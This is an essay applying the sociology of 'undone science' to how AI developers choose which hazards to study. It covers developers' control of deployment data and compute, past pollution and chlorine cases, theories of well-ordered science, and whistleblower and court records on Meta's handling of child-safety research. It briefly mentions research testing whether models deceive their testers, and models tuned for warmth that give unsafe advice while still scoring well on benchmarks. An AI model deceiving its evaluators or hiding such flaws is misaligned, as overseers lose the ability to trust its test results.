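# Undone science and the choice of which AI hazards developers study

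## Who studies AI hazards, and where the idea of undone science comes from

Undone science is research that social movements or civil society groups identify as valuable to the public but that nobody funds, finishes or pays much attention to. Sociologists of science introduced the term in the early 2000s and have applied it mostly to research on pollution, chemicals and medicine. The AI industry is unusual because developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train and release large AI models, sell products whose dangers nobody yet understands well and also employ many of the researchers who study those dangers. When managers at these companies decide which questions get staff, money, data and computing power, they also decide much of what the public will know about AI hazards.

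AI developers' choices about what to study also influence researchers elsewhere. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five large AI companies with six leading American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the universities did. Citation counts reflect an organization's size and fame as well as the merit of its work, but they give some idea of whose questions other researchers take up.

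### The hazards and the usual ways of studying them

Some AI hazards are present harms, which products already cause to users or third parties, such as a chatbot giving false medical advice, a hiring tool treating one group worse than another, or a lonely teenager coming to depend on an AI companion. Others are catastrophic risks, which are possible large-scale harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or people losing control of AI systems altogether.

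*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, instead sorts the risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from the spread of the technology through work and daily life. These categories cut across the division by time, since malicious use includes both current scams and future weapons, and malfunctions range from a made-up fact to a system that nobody can control. Bengio and colleagues also had to choose what to cover. The 2026 edition keeps to risks that arise with the most capable models and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition covered. A gap in coverage doesn't by itself point to a commercial motive, because nobody has the budget to study everything.

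Much of the developers' published safety work is alignment research or pre-release testing. Alignment research tries to make a model behave as its developer and users intend. A good deal of this work happens after the model's initial training on a large body of text, when trainers give it examples of good answers or reward answers that people or other models rate highly. To find problems before release, testers run the model through standard sets of questions, called benchmarks. They also measure whether it can do dangerous things and try to trick it into giving harmful answers, a practice the industry calls red-teaming. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced policies for testing and controlling their most capable models. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), these policies dealt mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks,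 cyberattacks, and models acting on their own.

Testing before release misses some harms even when testers aren't rushed. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice. They scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, which found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results. Finding such harms requires studying how models behave with the people who use them.

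### What developers hold and outsiders lack

Developers hold the records of that use, known as deployment data. Strauss and colleagues list what only the companies can see: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods that shaped a model's behaviour, and the results of internal evaluations. Suppose a university psychologist wants to know whether months of talking to a chatbot leave people more isolated. She can recruit volunteers and send out questionnaires, whereas the developer could follow the conversations themselves, across far more people, if someone there decided to investigate. Outsiders otherwise have to rely on databases of reported incidents, collections of chats that are old or heavily aggregated, and their own tests of the public product.

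Companies also choose which of their own records to examine. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, it covered people using the company's own app but not businesses that build products on the same models through a programming interface.

Outsiders also lack access to the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Developers increasingly rely on such systems for their own engineering and AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) starts from the observation that nobody has settled what developers should disclose about these systems. A researcher who wants to study the hazards of an unreleased model therefore needs a job at the company or its permission. Open-weight models,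 which anyone can download and run, are an exception. Outsiders can examine their inner workings, though a downloaded model comes without any record of how other people use it.

Computing power, or compute, is another constraint. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out the usual scientific check of building a second one to see whether a result holds. Compute is scarce inside the companies too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of the problem, starts from the fact that safety research, research on stronger models, and paying customers all compete for the same chips. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among different uses. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four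 years.

It is harder to tell how much compute goes to safety in practice. Gan's figure of 5 percent is an assumption the model needs and isn't drawn from any company's accounts. One developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure combines safety research with everything else the company does for itself. Gan's model also includes only one danger, loss of human control, so it can't address how a company divides its safety compute among different hazards. For undone science, that division matters at least as much as the total.

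These shortages compound one another, since an outsider who gains one kind of access may still be held back by the lack of another. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of legal disputes over AI, identifies seven kinds of advantage that developers and the firms deploying their models have over whoever is asking for evidence, including the model, the data, the compute and the analysis software. Debate tends to focus on access to the model or the data, but these alone do not determine how a system behaves.

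Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding much of this. Bengio and colleagues mention intellectual property, competition and security, but add that secrecy can also hide bad practice. One proposal is to give independent auditors access under strict conditions, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework", as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it. The auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and check its practices against agreed standards. This would help with doubtful claims, but less where a developer never studied a question and so made no claim, unless one of the standards required the study.

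### Where the term comes from

People suspected that money steers science long before Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002) introduced the phrase "undone science" in *Science Studies and Activism*. They wrote the article for their own field, science and technology studies, which looks at how societies produce science and technology. *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, Hess's overview of his own research, dates the first discussion of the concept to that article. Scholars in the field had mostly examined how scientists turn observations into accepted facts. Woodhouse and colleagues wanted to ask how research topics get chosen in the first place. They were interested in socially relevant areas that stay understudied, "often because there is no group with both money and interest in them". If there are enough such areas, they reasoned, the gaps may systematically distort the research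 of a whole field, or even of a society.

Woodhouse and colleagues gave three examples: green chemistry, alternative cancer treatment and nonviolent methods of national defence. Green chemistry is the clearest. Manufacturers could replace many hazardous solvents with harmless ones such as water, but the change was going more slowly than technology and cost allowed, partly because almost nobody outside a tiny community knew it was possible. The cancer example is less clear-cut, since a funder may pass over high-dose supplements simply because she expects them not to work. Woodhouse and colleagues admitted that no one can prove conclusively that a given balance of research is wrong, because no one has a formula for the correct balance. Anyone who accuses AI developers of getting the balance wrong faces the same problem.

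David Hess, one of the four, then built a book around the idea, *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*. Brian Martin, another of the four and so a friendly reviewer, explains the idea using the example of energy (Martin, 2007). Nuclear power and car design get heavy research funding, energy efficiency gets little by comparison, and the groups with money and power have the most say over what gets funded. As a result, environmentalists who favour the neglected option can't back it with as much authoritative research, which makes them look less credible.

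Later writers usually quote the definition of undone science from *Undone Science* (2010), an article by Scott Frickel and five co-authors, including Gibbon and Hess. It applies the term to areas of research that social movements and other civil society organisations identify as having potentially broad social benefit, and that are "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored". Under this definition, somebody outside the research establishment must have asked for the work, and the work must be missing or unfinished.

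They argue that elites in government and industry set the agendas for both public and private research money. Research has also grown more complex, expensive and dependent on equipment, so few people can do it without that money. Knowledge therefore tends to rest on the assumptions and material interests of privileged groups, even if nobody conspires or falsifies anything.

Frickel and colleagues stress that this is only a tendency. Funding comes from many sources, elites disagree among themselves, scientists keep some independence, and researchers can complete some projects without outside grants. Undone science sometimes gets done, although the results may be stigmatised and the researchers' standing damaged. Frickel and colleagues draw on four case studies, mostly from health and the environment, and leave open how far the pattern holds in other sciences.

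Several of these ways out seem less useful in AI. They mostly provide money or let researchers work without it, but a study of deployed models also needs records and systems that one company controls. A charitable foundation can pay the psychologist's salary for years without getting her access to the conversation logs. Still, many questions about AI can be studied with only a public chatbot, and the 2010 argument applies to those largely unchanged.

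Hess's book *Undone Science* (2016) defines undone science more precisely, as a "systematically produced absence of knowledge" that movements for industrial change and other organised publics consider potentially valuable for achieving their goals. The 2010 definition referred instead to potential benefit to society at large. The book also ties the absence more firmly to inequality, as seen in what funders treat as important. In *Science as Social Struggle*, a review from the left, Raza argues that Hess still does not go far enough, because he treats capitalism as a given background.

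Scholars have since extended the concept toward computing. Hess (2022), in *Undone Science and Smart Cities*, applied it to American campaigns against wireless electricity meters. Enguehard, Munch-Maccagnoni and Naibo (2026), in *What is ‘undone computer science’?*, applied it to computer science as a discipline. They found that researchers in the field sometimes point out the missing work themselves, without a social movement. They also mention that other scholars have compared the large technology companies to the tobacco industry.

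### Hidden answers and unasked questions

That comparison brings to mind cases in which a company's scientists discover that its product hurts people, managers bury the finding, and a lawsuit or leak reveals it years later. In those cases, someone did the study. If a developer never runs one, there is no finding to bury and no document for a court to demand, and everyone at the company can truthfully say they know of no evidence of harm. Strauss and colleagues say that commercial incentives may keep developers from publicising damaging results, or from doing the research thoroughly at all.

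The question is whether choosing what to study has replaced hiding results as the main way knowledge of AI hazards gets distorted. Establishing this would require showing that the neglected questions mattered and could have been answered, that developers' interests contributed to the neglect, and that hiding results has become the lesser problem. Showing only that developers leave some hazards unstudied is not enough, since every research organisation does.

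## Which unstudied questions count as undone science

Most possible questions about AI remain unstudied, and most of these gaps do no harm. A gap counts as undone science only if it meets certain conditions. The definition from Frickel and colleagues requires an outside request for the research and public value in doing it. Researchers must also be able to find an answer, and the people with the means to look for one must have passed the question over.

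### Checking a gap

Hess's review *Undone science and social movements* (2015) classes undone science as a known unknown, something people know that they don't know. For example, if a parents' association asks whether months of daily conversation with a companion chatbot leave teenagers lonelier, its request puts that unknown on record. A hazard that no one has thought of doesn't qualify, however serious it turns out to be.

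The loneliness question has public value whatever the answer is. If the chatbots do no harm, parents and schools can stop worrying about them, and if they do, regulators have something to act on. By contrast, finding out which chatbot personality keeps subscribers longest may be worth a lot of money, but mainly to the developer. A regulator worried about dependence might also want that answer.

Whether a question can be answered depends on who is trying to answer it, because the developer holds the conversation logs. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* adds that the companies with such data are the ones regulators might act against because of it. It makes more sense to call a question answerable if anyone, including the developer, could answer it with existing methods. If "answerable" meant answerable by outsiders, a company could stop a question from counting as undone science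 by withholding its records.

Some questions fail even that test. Nobody can observe how a system that hasn't been designed yet will behave, although researchers can look for the same tendencies in current models. Scientists also can't always do the missing work in time for a political decision, as Wehling, following Hess, warns in *Why Science Does Not Know*, a history of research on scientific ignorance. For example, a five-year study of teenagers and chatbots might report on models that their makers had long since replaced.

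It is hardest to show that anyone has passed over the question. If no study has been published, one may still be under way, or a company may have finished one and not released it. A question can also be passed over without being banned. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), an essay on AI-driven science, gives the example of Genesis, a large US government programme of AI infrastructure for research whose priorities omit climate science. Climate research remains legal, but the essay predicts that work outside the programme's agenda will go more slowly, attract less notice and have more trouble getting funded.

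Scientists may not notice that they are leaving questions unstudied. Wehling describes an ethnographic study in which the sociologist June Jeon watched researchers drop their topics when the funding ran out. The researchers saw this as maturity, because they expected a mature scientist to stay open to new problems.

### When scientists name the gap themselves

Enguehard and colleagues connect the concept less closely to social movements, because computer scientists sometimes identify the gaps in their own field. Their article introduces "Undone Computer Science", a June 2026 special issue of the journal *Philosophia Scientiæ*. The issue is part of a wider effort that includes conferences in Nantes in 2024 and Luxembourg in 2026. The organisers invited papers on any systematic failure to produce or spread knowledge, whether the cause was a limited method, a field's blind spots, industrial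 bias or the absence of some social groups from the research.

One article in the issue examines simpler alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's large models, which needs a lot of data and computing power. Its example is a program that lets users teach a computer to match gestures to sounds and come to understand the model by interacting with it. According to another article, software engineers put much effort into making programs handle more users and data, but too little into making them work well on a small scale. Enguehard and colleagues also use "undone" to describe the unsettled question of whether computer science is a science or a branch of engineering, but that sense has little to do with hazards.

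The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the available hardware helps decide which research ideas succeed. Manufacturers developed graphics chips for video games, and the chips later proved suitable for deep learning. An idea that needed another kind of chip could fail even if nobody opposed it. So a gap in research can have an industrial cause even where no company had a motive to create it.

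The narrower definition, which counts only questions that a movement has asked, is safer for judging developers. A movement's demand is public and dated, so anyone can check that the question had been raised. The looser definition lets researchers nominate their own neglected topics, so anyone who was refused a grant could claim that their topic is undone science. However, the narrower definition will miss questions that only insiders can see. For example, an employee who can read conversation logs may spot a worrying pattern that no campaigner could have known to ask about.

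### How the rules decide what looks missing

Jeff Howard, one of Frickel's co-authors, studied a dispute over chlorine whose two sides disagreed about what research was missing. He interviewed 27 people, including regulators, campaigners and industrial chemists, and analysed documents from the dispute. Industry had contaminated the Great Lakes region of North America with long-lasting chlorine compounds. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the United States and Canada, argued that manufacturers should give up most major uses of chlorine.

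American and Canadian regulators followed a rule of risk. They restricted an individual substance only when a detailed calculation showed it was dangerous, and the public bore the burden of proof. The campaigners wanted a rule of precaution, under which regulators would presume the whole class of compounds dangerous and manufacturers would have to justify any exceptions. Howard describes three pairs of done and undone research, and the gaps look different under each rule.

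Under the risk rule, government scientists investigate compounds one at a time. They do not systematically search for the unsafe ones among tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of products, by-products and breakdown products. Industry systematically develops new chlorine chemistry but does not develop alternatives as systematically. One source at the commission, who opposed the phase-out, granted that the world could live without chlorine but added, "We're kind of, in a way, captives of our past."

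Under the precaution rule, industry would have to develop those alternatives itself. The corresponding undone science would take much less work. Manufacturers would need to show which few chlorine chemicals were both essential and safe. They could afford this research, and the profits from those chemicals would give them a reason to do it. Under the risk rule, hardly anyone sees a need for this research, because manufacturers may sell whatever regulators haven't restricted.

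The systematic search for unsafe compounds is also what Howard calls undoable. There are too many compounds, they interact with each other and with living things, and neither the money nor the techniques exist. This makes the usual call for more research awkward, because anyone who asks for another study of a single compound tacitly accepts the case-by-case rule and helps preserve a system that can never finish its work. The campaign faded in the mid-1990s. A 2001 treaty required countries to phase out twelve pollutants, all of them chlorinated, but negotiators chose each one on its own documented record.

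AI developers mostly follow something like the risk rule, since they test one model before release and then test the next. A critic who believes that humanlike chatbots foster dependence in general couldn't confirm it from tests of a single model. She would want a study across companies and generations of models to see whether the humanlike manner causes the dependence. She might also ask for research on alternatives, such as the simpler methods in the special issue or assistants that don't imitate a friend, and she might want developers to show that the humanlike manner is both necessary and safe. An engineer whose job is to clear the next model for release wouldn't see the absence of this research as a gap.

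The parallel with chlorine is limited. A few companies make the models that most people use, so testing each model is far more manageable than testing a hundred thousand chemicals. But the combinations of model, instructions, connected software and user are, like the chemicals, too numerous to test in full. The case for presuming AI models dangerous as a class is also weaker. Chlorine's critics could point to long experience with the pesticide DDT and with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. AI models are built by the same method, but they can behave quite differently from each other, and a developer can often change a model's behaviour with further training.

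Technical standards can also hide a gap. Gwen Ottinger, another of the co-authors, worked with groups in California and Louisiana whose members lived near refineries and chemical plants and sampled the air with cheap devices called buckets. A bucket fills within minutes, so it can catch the burst of pollution during an accident, but Louisiana's legal limits are for averages over eight hours or a year. When campaigners announced that a sample taken near a refinery contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene, they were comparing a few minutes of air with a limit for a much longer period. State experts rejected comparisons of that kind.

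The buckets did have some effect. After residents of one neighbourhood documented high concentrations, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme there in 2002, but it measured long-term averages, which did not show the peaks that worried people. AI benchmarks are open to a similar complaint. Averaging a model's score over thousands of separate questions does little to show what happens on one very bad night in a conversation that has run for weeks.

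### Kinds of not knowing

Frickel and colleagues borrow three terms from the sociologist Matthias Gross. Nonknowledge is a known unknown that people consider worth pursuing. Negative knowledge is knowledge that people choose not to pursue because they judge it dangerous or not worthwhile. Nescience is ignorance of something that no one has even thought to ask about.

A campaign group and a company can agree that something is unknown but disagree about whether it is worth studying, so the same gap can be nonknowledge to the group and negative knowledge to the company. The parents' association thinks the loneliness study is worth doing, while a product manager may think it a waste of money because loneliness has many causes and the result would probably be ambiguous.

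Social movements can ask for research, but they can also steer scientists away from it and leave science undone, as companies can. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they avoided. Formal rules explained only part of this avoidance. One researcher wouldn't work with primates for fear of animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers felt unable to run trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, because Alcoholics Anonymous had persuaded so many people that only lifelong abstinence works.

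Avoiding a subject is sometimes sensible. Few people would want a developer to find and publish the easiest way for an amateur to make a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help. Such a study is possible, and perhaps hardly anyone outside the company has done it, but it fails the test of public value, at least if published.

Members of the same movement can also disagree about which research is missing. During fieldwork at a British breast cancer charity, Sahra Gibbon met many supporters who raised money for genetic research and thought it wrong for laypeople to tell scientists what to study. Only a marginal part of the wider movement saw the lack of research on environmental causes as a gap.

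Nescience is hard to illustrate, because anyone who can name an example already knows about it. *Unfolding the map* (Gaudet, 2015) uses a past case. Canada approved drugs containing calcitonin, a hormone that helps treat bone disease, almost thirty years before the government acted on evidence that long-term use might raise the risk of cancer. Nobody had anticipated the link. Once it appeared, scientists could study questions such as how the dose and length of treatment affect the risk. Even then, they seem to have left some of the possible cancers unstudied.

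It would be unfair to accuse a developer of passing over a hazard that nobody had imagined, but a developer can fairly be judged on whether it monitors its models after release. One that doesn't will find fewer surprises, and so will have fewer new questions to answer.

### Too little compared with what?

Woodhouse and colleagues admitted that nobody has a formula for the right balance of research, which is a problem for anyone who complains that developers study a question too little. Wehling stresses that even excellent research produces ignorance, because choosing one question means leaving others unstudied. A critic can supply her own standard, but then her complaint may reflect only her own preferences.

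The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls science well-ordered when it pursues the problems that would win approval in "an ideal conversation, embodying all human points of view", as Jung, Kaiser and Seide quote him. *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of Kitcher's proposal in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the procedure. People with different preferences learn about the possible research, listen to each other, revise what they want, and decide which problems matter and how much. Impartial experts then estimate the chances of success, an arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the participants vote. This process doesn't have to take place, but real decisions about research have to match the ones it would have reached.

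In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) defend a fair-share principle for funding medical research. When research on two diseases looks about equally promising, the money for each should be proportional to the suffering that disease causes. According to figures they cite, malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis accounted for 21 percent of the world's disease burden but received 0.31 percent of health research money, about one sixty-eighth of a fair share.

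A disease can go unstudied without anyone wishing its patients ill. Reiss and Kitcher take $800 million as the cost of developing a drug, and they expect large drug companies to ignore any disease whose patients can together pay less than that a year. Ten million patients who can each afford $10 a year would bring in only $100 million.

A baseline like this doesn't carry over well to AI, though it would be useful to critics of AI developers. Health agencies count deaths and lost years of healthy life whether or not anyone is working on a cure. For many AI harms, the missing studies are the ones that would measure the harm. For example, nobody can work out how much of a safety budget should go to loneliness without first finding out how much loneliness chatbots cause.

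The burden of a catastrophic risk depends on its probability, which experts dispute. A disaster that would kill a billion people has an expected toll of a million deaths if its chance is one in a thousand, but only a thousand deaths if its chance is one in a million. Two people could therefore apply the fair-share principle correctly and still arrive at very different budgets.

Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, argues that Kitcher's ideal gives no benchmark because nobody can know what its participants would decide. They would have to represent everyone alive and people not yet born, and work out how much support to give every project in every field. Philosophers still disagree about what the participants in John Rawls's similar thought experiment would choose, even though their task is far easier. Rawls's participants choose principles of justice from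 a short list, without knowing their own place in society. Asking a panel of real citizens wouldn't help much, because they lack the broad knowledge and the devotion to other people's wishes that Kitcher assumes.

Larroulet Philippi adds that the fair-share principle doesn't follow from the ideal. The participants might favour the worst-off, or put equal effort into a disease that is harder to treat. Even if they accepted the principle, they could use it only to compare diseases, not to weigh health against education or cosmology. Weighing biased hiring tools against engineered pandemics looks about as difficult.

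Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, agrees that critics need some standard but doubts that the usual arguments for democracy support Kitcher's. Real votes may produce good policies, but imagining a vote won't do the same, because people are bad at predicting the result. Individuals also have a right, within limits, to spend their own money on the research they choose. An AI company could make the same argument about its safety budget, but the argument is weaker where the company also controls the records that everyone else would need, because it then decides what other people can study with their money. Manuela Fernández Pinto, in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher paid too little attention to how the organisation of science has changed in recent decades, which limits his ideal as a guide for commercial research.

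Keren would keep the imagined conversation for a more modest purpose: if its participants would reject an agenda, that may be a sign that something has gone wrong. Larroulet Philippi also draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can recognise an improvement in justice without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. By the same reasoning, people can judge that a question deserves some of a developer's budget without knowing the ideal way to divide it, if the question affects millions of users and the company hasn't studied it but could answer it from records it already holds. Such judgements won't settle whether a topic that gets 30 percent of the budget should get 40.

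The definition of undone science also doesn't settle much between groups that disagree about what matters most. Critics of present harms complain that developers neglect discrimination, dependence and bad advice, while campaigners on extinction risk complain that developers neglect how people would keep control of far more capable systems. Both groups include people outside the companies, and both believe that their questions have enormous public value. Some on each side regard the other's questions as a distraction, which makes those questions negative knowledge in Gross's sense. Frickel and colleagues would expect such rival claims, because they treat the naming of gaps as part of a struggle between groups over what to study.

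The conditions are more useful for judging particular questions than whole fields, because developers do some work on both extinction risk and present harms. A campaigner on extinction risk might find many tests of whether models deceive their testers, but very little research on which benefits of AI people could get from narrower and less dangerous systems. The chlorine campaigners made a similar complaint about missing alternatives. A critic of present harms might find many measurements of biased wording, but no study that follows job applicants rejected by a hiring tool. Both could be right about their own question without showing that the other's field gets too much attention, because showing that would require the common scale that Larroulet Philippi argues Kitcher can't supply.

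## Suppressed results, discouraged studies and questions never asked

A company that has published no study of a hazard may never have looked, may have stopped an employee from looking, or may have looked and kept the result to itself. Each possibility leaves different evidence for a court or a journalist to find. Hazard knowledge, meaning knowledge of how a product can cause harm, how often and to whom, can go missing at five steps:

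| Step | Does a finding exist? | Who knows? | What trace remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks the question | No | Perhaps no one | Almost none, apart from budgets and job lists that lack the topic |
| Someone asks, but colleagues discourage the study | No, or only an early hint | The person who proposed it and whoever refused | A proposal, a lawyer's comments, people's memories |
| Researchers finish the study, but the company doesn't publish it | Yes | The researchers and their readers inside the company | Reports, data and emails, unless someone destroys them |
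| The company publishes a softened version | Yes, but the public sees a weaker one | The authors and whoever edited their work | Earlier drafts that differ from the published text |
| The company blocks outside researchers | Not outside the company | The researchers it turned away | Refused requests, closed accounts, restrictive terms of use |

Suppression means hiding, delaying or altering a finding that already exists, or punishing the person who made it. A study is discouraged when an employee proposes it and colleagues stop or narrow it before it can yield a finding. Agenda-setting, the choice of which questions get resources, happens before either of these, and a question that gets no resources may never be proposed, so no one has to refuse it.

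Findings can go unpublished for reasons other than suppression. Companies run many studies that nobody planned to publish, and a report can drop out of sight because its author changed jobs. Outsiders struggle to distinguish these cases from suppression. Facebook employees once published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts at once. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out that Facebook doesn't seem to have published any study of a measure that failed or made things worse. The public record would look the same whether the company had tried five other measures and kept quiet about them or had tried nothing else.

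Applying a stricter statistical standard to harms than to benefits can make a product look safer than it is, even if no one intends it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* compares the standards used in different studies of Facebook. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to well-being, they accepted any result that chance alone would produce less than one time in ten. Studies of possible harm around the 2020 American election used a stricter standard, which corrected for the number of outcomes tested. One of them found 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The probability of a result that strong by chance was 1.5 percent before the correction and 7.6 percent after it, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant, though it would have passed the looser test for benefits. Such corrections are good practice, and outside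 academics worked on the election studies, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone softened a result on purpose.

### Child safety research at Meta

The most detailed public record of how a technology company handled its own hazard research is about Meta. Most of it concerns social media and virtual reality (VR), so it is indirect evidence about AI models, although Meta develops those too.

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers publicly alleged that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive child safety studies so that the company could "establish plausible deniability", according to Space Daily's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025).

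Two of the six testified before a Senate subcommittee. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, told the senators that Meta bought the VR company Oculus in 2014 but had no researcher dedicated to whether its VR software was safe for children until 2022, when she took on the work. Leaked documents show that Meta employees were worrying about underage VR users by 2017. Probably few hazards go entirely unnoticed inside a large company, but for years nobody at Meta had the job of studying this one.

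Once she had that job, Savage wanted to know what percentage of children in VR experienced bullying, sexual assault or requests for nude photographs. She testified that Meta wouldn't let her do the research and made her feel that pressing the matter would put her job at risk. The company also turned down research meant to address its lack of data on underage users. Meta had a reason not to want that data. If it acknowledged that particular users were underage, Savage said, it would have to remove them to comply with American children's privacy law, and would then have fewer active users to report to shareholders.

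*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes lawyers reviewing Meta's research plans, data and reports at every stage. Sattizahn said that Meta also had outside contractors store reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he added that lawyers had ruled out entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge, and that they had forbidden some ways of analysing data that might make the products look harmful.

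Ten senators from both parties then wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025). They cited an internal "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review for research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Researchers were told not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image, and Meta denied proposals to study those topics directly. Its lawyers reportedly gave "regulatory concerns" and reputation as reasons.

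If Sattizahn's testimony is accurate, Meta softened one of his findings about harm in VR and then prevented later findings about psychological harm. In his early survey of VR users, 44 percent said they had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks, a broad category that ranged from rudeness to sexual advances. He testified that Meta told him to present the harm as an industry-wide problem, and then removed the questions about psychological harm from his research.

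The worst allegation concerns an interview in Germany. According to PBS (2025), which summarised a Washington Post article, a teenage boy told Sattizahn that strangers had sexually propositioned him through Meta's headsets. Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the boy's allegations.

A Meta spokesperson told Fox News that these claims were "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. The spokesperson said Meta had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people and, since the start of 2022, had approved nearly 180 studies at its VR division on issues including youth safety and well-being. Meta also denied that lawyers edited results, and said privacy rules required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn answered that the boy's mother had consented during the interview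 and that the researchers had collected nothing that could identify a child under 13. He added that he and the other whistleblowers had done many of the 180 studies themselves and had never alleged a blanket ban.

The number of approved studies is weak evidence unless it is compared with the number of proposals that lawyers refused or narrowed, a figure the senators asked Meta for. The whistleblowers' evidence is also limited, because they chose which documents to hand over, and people who left a company after a long quarrel may not be its fairest judges.

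Court records give the allegations some independent support. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four internal Meta documents from 2022 and 2023, which Judge Yvonne Williams read in a consumer protection case over Instagram. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers were, because government investigators could use them. In another, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, so attorney-client privilege didn't apply. She stressed that she had not decided whether Meta had done so.

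Meta called the advice "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*). It also said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). Even if that is true, it doesn't address the complaint that lawyers blocked research before it could produce findings.

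Judges have disagreed about when such advice loses its protection. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reported that a federal judge in California decided in January 2026 that the exception Williams had relied on didn't apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users. In July an appeals court left Williams's order standing because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had filed a brief supporting Meta.

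During a California trial in August 2026, the states revealed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teen safety to limit the chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". He testified that this was news to him, according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. If so, the lawyers had kept the data from the person best placed to act on it. In October, newly unredacted filings described Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study social media's effects on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

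### Zuckerberg's comparison with Apple

On September 15, 2021, the day after The Wall Street Journal published leaked Meta research on teenage girls and Instagram, Zuckerberg wondered in an email whether Meta should change its approach to research on social issues. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," he wrote. He said Apple had left responsibility with its users and had no large staff producing studies of the trade-offs, and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a Verge article, quotes the email, which was unsealed in February 2026.

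Zuckerberg complained about the incentives for reporting child sexual abuse material. Meta reported more of it than other companies did, and he thought this made people believe that Meta had more. The comparison with Apple is weak because, as 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* (2026) points out, Apple doesn't run a social network and so has less of this kind of harm to study. Zuckerberg was also guessing about what other companies did, so the email is much better evidence of his reasoning than of theirs.

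He did not order an end to the research either. Digitpatrox quotes one executive, Javier Olivan, who called trying to understand these issues "the responsible thing to do" but suggested limiting the work to areas with a clear correlation between the product and the problem. That limit would create its own difficulty, because someone has to study a problem before anyone can see the correlation. Another executive listed options, the most drastic of which was to disband the teams working on sensitive topics and hire outsiders when needed. The company took the milder step of centralising the teams, and says it still studies teenagers' well-being.

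In public, Zuckerberg used the research as a defence. In a response to the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reposted as *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, he asked why Meta would have built an industry-leading research programme if it wanted to ignore the results. That is a reasonable question about the years before the leak, but the email shows that he afterwards doubted whether such research was worth the trouble.

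Meta has also limited what outsiders can find out. According to CJR, it thwarted social scientists who tried to collect their own data from its sites, and disabled some of their accounts. It did share data with academics for a project on the 2020 election, and contributed $20 million to the project. Michael Wagner, who observed the project, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but told Tech Policy Press that the researchers had "independence by permission". Researchers who depend on a company's permission can produce sound answers and still be unable to pursue questions the company doesn't want studied.

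### Disputes over papers at Google

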